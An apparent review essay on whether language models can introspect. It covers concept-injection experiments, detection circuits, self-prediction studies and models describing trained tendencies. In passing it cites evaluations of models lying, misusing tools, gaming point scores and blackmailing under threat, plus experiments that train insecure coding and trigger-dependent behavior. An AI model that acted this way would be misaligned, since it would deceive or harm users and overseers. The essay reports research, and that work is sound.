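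Under Song and colleagues' definition, what counts as introspection depends on whether the third party may question the model. If so, the third party can ask it to name a river and look at the answer, using about the same amount of computation. Ackerman explains in *Introspection in LLMs* that researchers who study privileged access often test whether a model predicts its own output better than another model does. A model could pass that test by simulation.

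The case also depends on whether the model simulates its response without writing it out. If it writes "Amazon" in its reasoning and then reads the first letter, it fails Lindsey's internality criterion. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) similarly defines introspection as latent reasoning over a model's own policy (its tendencies to give one response or another) and distinguishes this from simulation in text.

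| Definition | Temperature judged from its own text | "I am a transformer," learned in training | Silent simulation of its own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comșa and Shanahan | Yes, if correct | No | Yes |
| Song and colleagues | No | No | Only if outsiders can't question the model |
| Lindsey | No, fails internality | No, fails grounding | Doubtful, may lack metacognitive representation |
| Singh and colleagues | No, lacks privileged access | No, lacks privileged access | No, lacks second-order computation |

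Internality is the most useful of these requirements for a comparison with Bem, because it separates internal information from information that comes from behavior. An internal cue in his sense doesn't have to meet the stricter standards, so the tendency to say "love" and the rule about the size of activations would both count, even if neither counts as introspection. Evidence that models don't meet Singh and colleagues' definition therefore doesn't show that they have to rely on their behavior.

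### Momentary states and lasting dispositions

Anger is a momentary state, unlike a disposition such as a short temper, which is a lasting tendency to react in certain ways to certain things. A man can tell that he is angry without thinking back over the past month. To know whether he is short-tempered, he has to consider how often he loses his temper and what provokes him, and he may be calm when someone asks.

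A language model's momentary states are patterns in its activations. Its dispositions depend on its weights and show up only in what it does, or would do, over a range of inputs. Sampling temperature is like a disposition, though it isn't part of the weights, because it stays the same through a whole reply and a single ordinary word gives little sign of it.

Character is a disposition, because calling a model honest or harmful is partly a prediction about how it will behave on tasks it has not yet been given. OpenAI linked a pattern in GPT-4o's activations to morally questionable characters. This pattern might be weak in a harmful model that is answering a polite question about itself, or strong in a harmless model that is summarizing a crime novel. Even a perfectly introspective report of the pattern would therefore be only one piece of evidence about the model's character.

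Zakharova argues that models can't introspect, in part because they lack a lasting subject. On this view, rereading a chat history at each step doesn't give a model the kind of continuity that links a person's experiences. This objection matters less for a model's knowledge of its own dispositions, because the weights last from one conversation to the next. There is therefore a stable fact about how the model tends to behave, whether or not there is a lasting subject.

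A model might learn about one of its own tendencies without reading a record of its behavior. It could silently simulate its responses to several situations and generalize from them, which would resemble self-perception but with imagined behavior. Or fine-tuning could give it both the tendency and a correct description of it. Singh and colleagues raise this possibility about an experiment in which models learned to make choices by certain rules and could later report those rules in a separate conversation. The models had no earlier choices to read there, but they may have retrieved a stored fact about themselves instead of monitoring how they decide.

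A model's description of its own disposition is hard to classify. It is better grounded than "I am a transformer" if nobody trained the model to give it, but it may not depend on the disposition in the way Lindsey requires. To test that, researchers would have to change the disposition and see whether the description changes too. They can alter a momentary state by changing the activations and then ask again, but changing a disposition usually requires retraining the model, and the same change to the weights could alter the behavior and the description separately.

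## How well models detect their own internal states

To check a model's report about its internal state, a researcher has to know what that state is. With concept injection, the researcher creates the state by adding a pattern to the model's activations. The text stays the same, so the model can't learn about the change from its prompt.

### Concept injection step by step

Lindsey used the method on several of Anthropic's Claude models. He began by finding a pattern for each of 50 randomly chosen words. For "bread", he gave the model the request "Tell me about bread" and recorded its activations at one layer just before it replied. He then subtracted the average activations that the same request produced with other words:

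bread vector = activations for "bread" − average activations for other words

The result is a long list of numbers that captures roughly what sets bread apart from other topics.

In a new conversation, Lindsey told the model that he could inject "thoughts" into its neural network and would do so on half of the trials. He asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. While the model processed this question and wrote its answer, he added the vector to its activations at each token:

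new activations = ordinary activations + strength × bread vector

Another model graded the answers. An answer counted as a success only if it was coherent and reported an injected thought before correctly naming the concept. Requiring this order rules out a model that infers the injection from its own words.

At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials. None of Anthropic's released models reported an injected thought in 100 trials where nothing was injected. A model with a true false-alarm rate of 3% would have only about a 5% chance of producing no false alarms in 100 trials. Opus 4 and 4.1 were the most capable models in the study, but newer models have since replaced them, so the 20% figure may be out of date.

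Success depended heavily on where and how strongly Lindsey injected the vector. Opus 4.1 did best with injections about two thirds of the way through its layers, at strengths of 2 or 4. At low strengths, it usually said that it had noticed nothing. At high strengths, the concept dominated the answer, and the model made odd claims such as seeing a speck of dust. After injections in later layers, it sometimes reported noticing the thought only after it had begun to talk about it. Other failures were less predictable. In one trial with "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and then remarked that the ocean was calm.

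Lindsey tested the simplest alternative explanation, that an injection makes the model more likely to say yes to anything. He injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions to which the answer was no, and the model did not say yes more often. He also tested whether the model claims to detect a thought because this lets it talk about the injected concept. He invited the model to discuss any concept it liked if it had detected nothing, and it still succeeded on 18% of 50 trials.

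The model did much worse without an explanation of the experiment. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injections raised the rate of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%. But only 2 of the 50 answers showed any sign that the model had recognized the concept.

Even a successful answer may be partly confabulated. Opus 4.1 described one injected thought as overly intense and said it stood out unnaturally. Lindsey could check that a thought had been injected and that the model had named it correctly, but he could not check the rest of the description.

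### An injection or just something odd?

In Lindsey's experiment, the model's internal state is unusual on exactly the trials in which he injected something. A model that can detect only that something is odd would therefore do as well as one that can detect injections. To distinguish these two abilities, Singh and colleagues added trials in which they changed only the prompt, telling the model in more than a dozen sentences that it was obsessed with a concept such as sushi and had to bring it up in every reply. The correct answer on these trials was that there had been no injection.

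The tests covered five open-weight models. The table shows how often three of them reported an injection when their only options were "injection" and "no injection".

| Model | Nothing done | Real injection | Prompt only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0% | 11% | 49% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20% | 36% | 33% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0% | 0% | 4% |

The other two models, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B, detected real injections with few false alarms, as Claude had, but they also often reported an injection when only the prompt had changed. So four of the five models made this mistake, and the fifth hardly ever reported an injection.

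A "yes" on a prompt-only trial is defensible, since someone has tried to introduce a thought through the prompt. Singh and colleagues therefore ran a version with three possible answers: an injection, a manipulated prompt, or nothing. The models still couldn't reliably distinguish injections from manipulated prompts. In one version of the task, when the injection was real, Llama 3.1 70B answered "injection" 40% of the time and "manipulated prompt" 38% of the time.

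The model's answers may still contain a little information about the source of the interference. When only the prompt had changed, the model answered "injection" 17% of the time. Among trials in which it reported interference, it answered "injection" 52% of the time after a real injection and 38% after a manipulated prompt. Rates varied widely between concepts, so this is weak evidence at best.

The prompt-only trials also make the result harder to interpret. A model can get them right without introspection, because the manipulation is in the prompt, yet on 55% of them Llama 3.1 70B said that nothing had happened. A model that misses a dozen sentences about sushi may simply be bad at the task, in which case its mistakes are weaker evidence about its access to its own activations.

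In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Jiahong Zou and co-authors reject the contrast between introspection and anomaly detection. They argue that detecting an odd internal state is introspective by Lindsey's criteria if the report depends on that state by an internal route. This seems right as a matter of definition, but a model can report little about itself from a signal that means only "something is odd".

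### Noticing a thought without knowing what it is

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, argue that models can tell that a concept was injected but not which one. They repeated Lindsey's experiment on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injected thought on 4% to 54% of coherent trials but named the right concept on only 1% to 14%. Neither model reported an injection in the trials without one, but there were only 30 of these for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

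The models' wrong guesses were common, concrete and pleasant words, whatever concept the researchers had injected. If the models had a vague impression of the concept, we would expect wrong guesses to be related to it, such as "river" for "ocean". When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 75% of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21%. Lindsey saw something similar in a version of Claude Opus 4 that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals. When it falsely reported an injected thought, its most common answers included "apple" and "elephant".

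Qwen's correct guesses also came later than its wrong ones. Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into the answer, while correct guesses took about 15 words when the injection was at layer 20 and 43 words when it was at layer 35. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped injecting the concept before the model began its answer, the model reported an injection about as often as before but mentioned the concept much less after injections in the later layers. They conclude that the model first detects something unusual and later produces the right word because the continuing injection makes that word more likely.

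They compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, who make up plausible reasons for choices whose causes they can't observe. The comparison fits the answer "apple", which sounds sincere but has no basis. It fits correct answers less well, because an injection that makes a model say "bread" is at least the right kind of cause.

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected one of nine concepts into the earlier part of a conversation with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and looked at which concept it then favored. Its answers carried some information about the injected concept, up to 1.05 bits. Perfect identification of nine equally likely concepts would require about 3.17 bits. Lederman and Mahowald reply that the earlier injection may have made the concept more likely to come up without the model recognizing it.

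The study's own controls also show how fragile the basic effect is. At many layers, an injection made Qwen just as likely to say that another model had received an injected thought as to say that it had received one itself. Even at a layer and strength where that didn't happen, Qwen said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and it said yes on 16% of coherent trials when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts more often than either, so the effect doesn't disappear, but some "yes" answers in such experiments clearly have nothing to do with introspection.

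### What happens inside the model

Detection seems to involve more than a bias toward "yes", because a single direction that makes "yes" more likely can't fully explain which concept vectors a model detects. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, tested this on Gemma 3 27B with 500 concepts. They found the direction that best separated the concepts the model often detected from those it usually missed. When they gave the easily detected concepts a hard concept's value along that direction, detection fell from 66% to 39%. But it fell almost as far, to 44%, when they kept the original value and replaced the rest of the vector.

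Macar and colleagues traced detection to a two-stage circuit. In the layers soon after the injection, features (patterns that researchers isolate in the activations) respond to the disturbance. The researchers call these features evidence carriers, and different concepts activate different ones. In later layers, "gate" features push the model to answer "No". The evidence carriers suppress the gates, which lets the model report that it has detected something. Largely separate mechanisms in still later layers name the concept. This agrees with the behavioral evidence that models can detect an injection without identifying the concept.

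Zou and colleagues used a different task and looked at attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. They gave a model ten labeled words and injected a concept at one of them or at none. The model had to answer with a label or "none". They took its answer from the probabilities for the first token of the reply, so the model had no earlier words of its own to read. Three small models chose the right position on 44% to 66% of injected trials, compared with 10% for a random guess among the positions. They correctly answered "none" on 63% to 89% of trials without an injection.

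The models' reports of where an injection occurred depended mostly on two groups of attention heads. The first, 32 heads in the middle layers, influenced whether the model reported any position. Zou and colleagues call these gate heads, which are different from Macar and colleagues' gate features. The second, one or two router heads in a later layer, influenced which position the model reported. To show this, the researchers combined the gate heads' outputs from a run with an injection at one position with the router heads' outputs from a run with an injection at another. The models named the router heads' position on about 38% to 40% of trials and the gate heads' position on 3% to 5%.

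The researchers also set the gate heads to the values they have when there is no injection. The models then mostly answered "none", even when the router heads still carried information about the position. So a model may have usable information about its state but fail to report it because a separate mechanism has not detected anything to report.

Both circuits show that detection involves more than a general tendency to agree, but neither shows that the model represents its own states as such. A circuit that implements Singh and colleagues' rule about activation size could also have an evidence stage and a gate. But Zou and colleagues found that random vectors of the same size don't produce correct answers, so size alone can't explain their results.

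### Neurofeedback

Injected concepts are artificial, and a model might be better or worse at detecting states that arise on their own. Ji-An and co-authors tested such states in 2025 with a task based on neurofeedback, in which people watch a signal from their own body or brain and learn to control it. As Singh and colleagues describe the task, the researchers recorded a model's activations for short sentences about everyday conduct, such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried." They measured how far the activations pointed in a chosen direction and divided the sentences into high and low groups. They then gave the model a series of labeled sentences and had it predict the label of a new one.

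Models predicted the labels well, which Ji-An and co-authors took as evidence that models can monitor their own activations. But the label also depends on the sentence, because the sentence determines the activations. If the chosen direction separates kind acts from cruel ones, the model can learn from the examples that sentences about kind acts are labeled 1, without monitoring its activations.

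Singh and colleagues tested this in two ways. First, they shuffled the moral labels before using them to find a direction. This produced an arbitrary direction that still gave every sentence a label, but the labels no longer matched anything obvious in the text. The models' accuracy fell almost to what they would have got by always choosing the more common label. Second, they looked at directions along which the activations vary most, and trained a simple classifier to predict the labels from the input embeddings alone, which are the numbers that represent each token before any layer has processed it. The classifier did as well as the models or better. Anyone with the text could therefore have predicted the labels, so the task doesn't require privileged access.

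Aoki and colleagues designed a test in which a model's text reveals nothing about its internal state. They told the model to maximize a score but allowed it to output only one fixed sentence. After each of 50 turns, it received a score from 0 to 100, which a classifier computed from its activations, for instance from how positive they were in tone. The model was never told what the score measured. In one condition a more positive state earned a higher score, in another it earned a lower one, and in a third the scores were random. A model that could sense and adjust its state should have become more positive in the first condition and less positive in the second.

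The researchers ran 120 comparisons across four models, three kinds of sentence, five layers and two measures. They found a statistically significant difference in the expected direction in 45, which is too many to be due to chance because they corrected for the number of tests. But most of the effects came from one set of sentences and one model, and all of them were small. In the tests of tone they plotted, the activations became more positive under all three kinds of feedback, including random scores.

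The task measures control of a state, which is harder than detecting it. A woman can know that she is hungry without being able to make herself less hungry by trying. The weak results therefore count against strong claims about control, but they don't show that the models lacked information about their states.

A more natural test of privileged access uses a model's knowledge of grammar. A language model assigns a probability to any sentence, and researchers can compare these probabilities with the model's answers when asked whether a sentence is grammatical. A match is weak evidence of privileged access, because most models have learned much the same English. A stronger test is whether a model's judgments follow its own probabilities more closely than they follow another model's. Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald examined this in 2025. According to Lederman and Mahowald, the study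 showed that some smaller models fail to introspect about their knowledge of language.

### Does training reveal an ability or install one?

Training can greatly improve a model's reports of its internal states. Singh and colleagues cite work by Rivera and Africa, who fine-tuned a Qwen model to detect injections and reached 95.5% detection with no false alarms. Training may have taught the model to report injections it could already detect, or it may have given the model a new ability to detect them.

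Macar and colleagues make a good case for the first possibility. They suspected that models learn in training to deny having thoughts, so they removed the direction in Gemma 3 27B's activations that is responsible for refusing requests. Detection rose from 11% to 64%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7%. They also trained a single vector to add to the model's activations, which raised detection by 75 percentage points, even for concepts not used in training, with no meaningful rise in false alarms. This vector is the same whether or not there is an injection, so the model must already have had information that distinguished the two cases.

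Ordinary training also affects how well a model detects injections. Before its conversational training, Gemma reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. To find out when this changes, Macar and colleagues used OLMo, whose developers publish versions from each stage of training. The change came during preference training, which shows a model pairs of replies and teaches it to favor the better one. The researchers then repeated this stage with several variations, starting from a version of OLMo that had not yet been through it.

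| Further training | Detection rate minus false-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| None | −11.5 points |
| Preferred replies only | −13.5 points |
| Pairs of replies | +14.4 points |
| Pairs with preferences shuffled | +0.6 points |
| Pairs with preferences reversed | −21.8 points |

The subject of the replies made little difference, and no single subject was necessary. The model apparently learned to tell the two cases apart as a side effect of learning to prefer some replies to others, though it isn't clear why.

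Results on other states give more support to the idea that training installs something new. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Zilu Tang and co-authors trained models to report low-level signals, such as how active a given neuron was at a given word. After ordinary fine-tuning, the reports were accurate on new text. But when the researchers changed the neuron's value directly, the reports often did not change to match, especially for neurons in later layers.

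Suppose a neuron is usually active on French words. A model can learn to report a high value for it whenever the text is French, and it will usually be right without reading the neuron. If someone sets the neuron to zero while the text remains French, the model will still report a high value, which is an example of causal bypass.

To prevent this, Tang and colleagues also trained the model on altered values. Their method minimizes the following quantity:

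w × (error on natural values) + (1 − w) × (error on altered values) + β × (change in the model's ordinary predictions)

The second term penalizes a model that guesses from the text, because the altered value is random. The third term limits other changes to the model. With this training, reports followed the altered values much better, and accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of text also improved.

A model that had learned to report the values of some neurons could do so at other positions in the text, but not for other neurons or layers. When the researchers left the model's processing of the original text unchanged and trained only the processing that came afterwards, the reports did not follow altered values at all. So the untrained model doesn't seem to have a route from these neurons to its answers, and training has to build one for each.

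According to Singh and colleagues, Li and co-authors (2025) fine-tuned models to explain features and causes in their own computations, and the models explained themselves better than other models could explain them. Li and co-authors concluded that models have privileged access. Singh and colleagues answer that a model already works with its own system of internal patterns, while another model must first learn to translate them. On this view, the advantage is real but doesn't require any special ability to look inward. The advantage may still matter for a comparison with Bem, because internal cues are made from information that a model can use more easily than an outsider can.

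### Faint, ambiguous and unreadable cues

Under Bem's second postulate, an internal cue can fail by being weak, ambiguous or uninterpretable, and language models show all three kinds of failure. The clearest examples of weak cues are low-strength injections, which Opus 4.1 usually missed. Ordinary states may often be weaker still, since no experimenter has amplified them.

But faintness is only part of the explanation. Zou and colleagues compared concepts that their models located well with ones they located badly. The well-located concepts caused changes in the gate heads only 1.04 to 1.22 times as large. The more important difference was in how well those changes matched what the heads were set to pick up, which differed by factors of 1.13 to 3.85. A model can therefore read one signal much more easily than another of about the same strength.

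Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, give an example of a model that can't report information present in its activations. They altered the activations of one of nine sentences and asked a version of OLMo which one it was. At an early stage of pretraining, a simple classifier could find the altered sentence from the model's activations 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were right 11.1% of the time, the same as random guessing. By the end of its basic training, the classifier was right 99.1% of the time and the model 89.6%. The comparison favors the classifier, which learned from 288 labeled examples while the model had none, but the early model still couldn't use the very clear trace of the change in its activations.

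The same classifier was right 37% of the time on an untrained network, so such traces arise easily. A trace is an internal cue only if it can affect what the model reports about itself.

A fourth kind of failure, which isn't on Bem's list, occurs when a model has a readable cue but denies it. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues examined what their Qwen model would answer if its processing stopped at each layer, and found clear signs of detection that faded in the final layers. When they gave the model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, it reported 39.9% of injections instead of 0.3%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. A model with a suppressed cue may describe itself using a general theory, such as the idea that AI assistants have no thoughts to detect, however clear the cue is.

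When internal cues are ambiguous, behavior has more influence on self-reports. A sense that something is odd can have many explanations. Similarly, the students in Zanna and Cooper's experiment felt tense and accepted the pill as the reason. In one experiment, Lederman and Mahowald made it look as though the model had already said the injected concept by replacing its usual "Ok" reply to the instructions with a word such as "Bread." Without an injection, this word never led either model to report an injected thought. With an injection, it helped the models name the concept much more than it helped them detect the injection. At one layer, Qwen's rate of correct answers rose from 6% to 24%.

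The models may just have repeated a word already in the conversation. But Bem's theory would also predict this pattern. On that theory, the model detected from an internal cue that something had happened, then inferred what it was from something the model had apparently said.

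## What models know about their own tendencies and reasons

Detecting an injected concept gives a model information about its state at one moment, but describing its character requires information about how it tends to behave. The best evidence that models have any such information comes from *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether a model can predict its own answers better than another model trained on them.

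### Predicting one's own answers

In a typical question, the researchers told the model to suppose that someone had given it the list "Laos, Peru, Fiji" and asked for the next country. The model had to predict the second letter of its reply without writing out any reasoning. The researchers then asked for the next country in a separate conversation. If the reply was "Togo", the correct prediction was "o". Other questions were about whether a number would be even, or whether the model would choose the option that made more money.

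At first, the models did about as well as they would have by always guessing the most common answer to each type of question. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behavior, and fine-tuned a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behavior. The table shows how accurate the predictions were on question sets kept out of training.

| Model whose answers are predicted | Its own predictions before training | Its own predictions after training | Rival's predictions after training |
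|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.6% | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |
| Llama 70B | 26.4% | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |

GPT-4o and Llama each predicted their own behavior better than the other model could, so the advantage doesn't come from one of them being more capable. More examples would probably not have closed the gap, because GPT-4o's predictions of Llama stopped improving after about 10,000. But the advantage was only 0.8 percentage points for the older GPT-3.5.

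The model could have stored this knowledge in training, or it could work it out when asked. Stored answers can't explain the result, because the questions were new. A stored summary of the model's habits is more plausible, but the rival model could have learned such a summary from the same examples.

Another experiment counts against the idea that models predict themselves from a stored self-description. Binder and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT-4o model that had already learned to predict its own behavior on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The training included no predictions, but it also changed how the model answered other questions. On questions where its answers had changed, its predictions matched its new behavior 35.4% of the time and its old behavior 21.7% of the time. A model relying on a stored description of its old self should have matched its old behavior more often.

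Binder and colleagues suspect that the model silently simulates its answer and then reads off the letter. This would explain why the ability fails when, for instance, models have to predict the name of the main character in a story they would write. A model can compute its next word silently, but the name may depend on many words it hasn't written yet.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that the models needed fine-tuning before they showed much self-knowledge, and that Binder and colleagues didn't control for how similar the two models were. The second objection matters because a model that behaves almost exactly like Llama could predict Llama by simulating itself, so the size of the advantage depends partly on which model is used for comparison.

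Models can also learn to predict single answers without learning much about their general tendencies. Blandfort and Pawar gave four newer models similar training. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on single prompts rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, and Qwen3 30B's from 34.2% to 70.2%. But the training barely improved the models' predictions of how they behave across many situations. The correlation between predicted and actual behavior went from 0.18 to 0.19 for Llama and from 0.13 to 0.20 for Qwen.

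### Randomly assigned preferences

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested knowledge of something more lasting, namely how much weight a model gives to different considerations when it chooses. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on the choices of 100 imaginary agents. Macbeth, for example, chose between condos, and Thor chose between refrigerators. The options always differed in five attributes, and a computer gave each attribute a random weight from −100 to 100. The agent chose the option with the higher score:

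score = sum over the five attributes of (weight × value of the attribute)

Suppose Macbeth gives ceiling height a weight of −60 and natural light a weight of 20, and the other attributes are equal. A condo with values of 0.9 for height and 0.8 for light scores −38, while one with 0.2 and 0.3 scores −6, so he chooses the second, which has a lower ceiling and less light.

The models saw 50 choices by each agent but never the weights. Plunkett and colleagues then had the models make new choices and estimated the weights that best explained those choices. In separate conversations, they asked the models to report how heavily they were weighting each attribute. They also trained the models to report the weights of half the agents and tested the models on the other half. The table shows how well the reported weights correlated with the estimated ones.

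| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, without the preference training | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After learning the preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training in reporting weights | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The best of these figures are close to the accuracy that Morris and colleagues found in people choosing homes. Common sense can't explain them, because the preferences were assigned at random, and Macbeth was as likely to dislike high ceilings as to like them. The models also couldn't use the most obvious kind of self-perception, because the conversation contained no earlier choices from which to infer how much weight they gave each feature.

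Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether the models introspected. Training on the choices might also have given the models a tendency to report the right weights without introspecting. In that case, they would be relying on stored knowledge, even though nobody had stated the weights in the training data.

Another difficulty is that the preferences belonged to Macbeth and Thor. Anyone who sees 50 of Macbeth's choices can work out what he likes, and models can do something similar during fine-tuning. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes models that learn only how far an unnamed "City 12345" is from other cities and can then identify the city. A model might likewise learn that Macbeth dislikes high ceilings and use this fact both to choose for him and to report his weights. This would be an inference much like the one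 Bem describes, but made during training and about someone else.

Practice in reporting weights also helped with 100 new agents whose preferences the researchers had not trained into the models. GPT-4o's correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 and GPT-4o mini's from 0.40 to 0.70. The first round of fine-tuning can't have stored these weights, but common sense is again a possible explanation. A model's ideas about what people want from a breakfast cereal could guide both its choices and its reports.

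### Describing a trained tendency

In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Jan Betley, Xuchan Bao and their co-authors studied models' own tendencies. For example, they fine-tuned models to make risky choices between two lotteries, without labeling any option as risky. When asked to describe its predisposition in such choices, a model answered "Risk-seeking." This is an example of behavioral self-awareness, a fine-tuned model's ability to describe a trained tendency without having seen examples of the description.

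In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated three of these experiments on open models. One model learned to prefer a 50% chance of a large reward to a smaller certain one, and another learned to write insecure code. Others played a game in which they had to get a person to say a secret word, such as "ring", without saying it themselves. The researchers then asked the models questions such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?" and "Which word do you want the user to say?" Even with a very small change to a single layer, the models described the trained tendency in 100% of answers about risk, 85% about code, and 56% or 66% about the word game, depending on the word.

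Wang and colleagues hypothesize that fine-tuning produced the risk result by pushing the model's activations toward a general concept of risk that the model already had and used in many tasks. They fine-tuned one layer of Gemma 3 12B and found that the training added almost the same vector to the model's activations whatever the text was about, even for a passage on the battle of Trafalgar. When they trained the model to play safe, the words most closely associated with this vector included "cautious" and words for "reduce" in several languages. They also trained a vector directly and added it to the ordinary model, which then described itself as the fine-tuned model had.

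If so, the same push makes the model both take the gamble and call itself "risk-seeking", without looking up a stored description or examining its own choices. The self-description can still be good evidence of the tendency, just as a child's cough can be good evidence of a rash when one virus causes both.

Lindsey argues that a model's ability to describe itself correctly comes at least partly from an introspective mechanism like the one that detects injected concepts, since a single vector is enough to produce it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* also suggests that self-description and concept detection may be related. They may well be, but an injected concept can also make a model say "bread" without recognizing anything. One test would be to ask the risk-trained model about other people. If the vector only makes the model talk about risk, it should describe them as risk-seeking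 too.

The descriptions are at least specific, in that the vectors don't simply make a model report faults in general. When Bozoukov and colleagues added the vectors for risk to a model and asked about its code, only 18% to 22% of its answers described the code the way the code-trained model had.

But models have more trouble describing a tendency that depends on the situation. Wang and colleagues trained Gemma to take risks when the prompt contained a trigger and to avoid them otherwise. The trained model did this almost perfectly on new examples but was worse than the original model at reporting that it had such a trigger. Betley, Bao and their co-authors got better results on this task, so the failure may not be general.

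Whatever the mechanism, these models have an internal cue in Bem's sense, because information about the trained tendency reaches their answers without passing through any behavior they can observe. This counts against the claim that a model's cues about its own character are always weak. But the experiments use intensive training that pushes one trait in one direction, and most of a model's tendencies don't come from training like that.

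### Predicting ordinary behavior

Blandfort and Pawar tested what models know about tendencies that nobody had specially trained into them. They used nine evaluations:

- demographic bias in decisions such as loans
- knowledge of academic subjects
- giving up a correct answer when a user disagrees
- picking a wrong answer because it earns more points
- misusing tools under pressure
- lying under pressure
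- breaking an airline's rules for a customer
- passing a customer on to human staff
- harmful acts, such as blackmail, when the model's goals are under threat

The sample is described as twelve models but contains nine, three of which were tested both with and without reasoning. Those three, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, were all recent and highly capable.

Each evaluation has several conditions. In the one about users who disagree, for instance, each academic subject is a condition. The researchers measured how often a model gave up correct answers in each subject, such as history or chemistry, and asked it to predict those rates. The score is the correlation between predicted and measured rates across conditions, and a model that predicts the same rate for every condition scores zero.

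| Information given | Asked about itself | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.16 (asked about AI agents in general) |
| The model's measured rates in other conditions | +0.19 | +0.28 (an outside analyst with the same record) |
| The exact test items | +0.24 | +0.28 (asked about AI agents in general) |

Given only a description, models could barely predict where they would misbehave. Their predictions improved when they saw the exact items, but were no more accurate when they were asked about themselves than about "capable AI agents in general". The difference between +0.24 and +0.28 is small enough to be due to chance.

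These correlations need a yardstick, because even a perfect predictor wouldn't reach 1. Suppose that in the long run a model gives way on 30% of history questions. In a test of 20 questions, we would expect it to give way on 6, but 4 or 8 would be unremarkable. The measured rate therefore differs from the true one by luck, and no prediction can match the luck. Blandfort and Pawar estimated how well two independent measurements would agree, which they call reliability, and calculated a noise ceiling from it:

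noise ceiling = √reliability

If the reliability is 0.64, the expected ceiling, even for a perfect predictor, is a correlation of 0.8. The researchers dropped cases with reliability below 0.5, so the low scores don't come from behavior that was too erratic to predict. Even with the exact items, the typical self-prediction reached only 27% of its ceiling.

A low score could also mean that the models all behave alike, which would leave a model nothing special to know about itself. To check this, Blandfort and Pawar correlated each model's behavior with the average behavior of the others and calculated

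model-specific share = 1 − (correlation with the others ÷ noise ceiling)²

For example, a correlation of 0.6 and a ceiling of 0.9 would give a share of 0.56. The share was only about 0.04 for academic knowledge, because the same subjects are mostly hard for different models. It was as high as 0.97 in the airline tasks, so in some evaluations there was a lot for a model to know about itself.

The most direct test compared each model's answers about itself with the behavior of every model. When models had seen the exact items, their answers correlated at 0.27 with their own behavior and at 0.25 with that of other models. The average of the other models' predictions about themselves correlated more strongly with a model's behavior, at 0.35. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models describe themselves using a general theory of AI assistants, presumably learned from text about such assistants.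 More capable models seem to have a better theory but no clear advantage in self-knowledge, although the study was too small to rule out a modest one.

One result gave slight evidence that models draw on information about themselves. When the researchers showed models the exact items from the knowledge test and asked how another named model would do, the predictions matched the predicting model's own results (0.28) better than the named model's (0.21). Apparently, a model starts working on a question as it reads it, and its own difficulties then affect its prediction for any model. This fits Binder and colleagues' idea of simulation, but the model doesn't seem to treat the information as being about itself.

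The correlations measure whether a model can predict where it gives in, not how easily it gives in overall. Someone may know that they give in easily without knowing that they do so more often about history than about chemistry. But the models' predictions of their overall levels were generic too. In the test of tool misuse, every model predicted that it would never misuse tools, which was true of GPT-5.5 but false of most of the others.

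Blandfort and Pawar offer a hypothesis for why single answers are easier to predict than tendencies. While a model processes a prompt, its activations already contain information about its answer, so training only has to connect that information to a report. A rate across many situations isn't represented while the model processes any one of them, so training can only store it as a fact. The hypothesis may also explain why models can report a trained taste for risk, since the vector that Wang and colleagues found is present whatever the model is reading.

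Training a model to store facts about its own behavior is difficult. When Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned models on records of the models' own behavior, the models learned to predict the kind of behavior in the records, but the training also changed how they behaved. A model's predictions could therefore partly describe how it behaved before the training. The models also didn't consistently get better at predicting other kinds of behavior.

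### A model with its own record

Blandfort and Pawar's records allow a direct test of whether a language model is in the position of an outside observer, as Bem's second postulate implies people are when their internal cues are weak. A model with useful inside information about its tendencies should be able to combine it with its record and do better than an observer who has only the record, as people did in Morris and colleagues' study.

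The models did worse than the observer, scoring +0.19 against +0.28. The observer was Claude Sonnet 4, which knew the name of the model whose record it was reading. But Claude Sonnet 4 may have been better than some of the other models at finding patterns in a table of rates, so a model could have inside information about itself and still score lower.

A second experiment removes that problem. On five of the evaluations, six of the smaller models each read the records of all six and predicted how the model that produced each record would behave in other conditions. Because every model read its own record and the other five, differences in skill at reading records cancel out. The average correlation was 0.24 when models read their own record and 0.25 when they read another model's. Telling a model whose record it was reading made no difference either.

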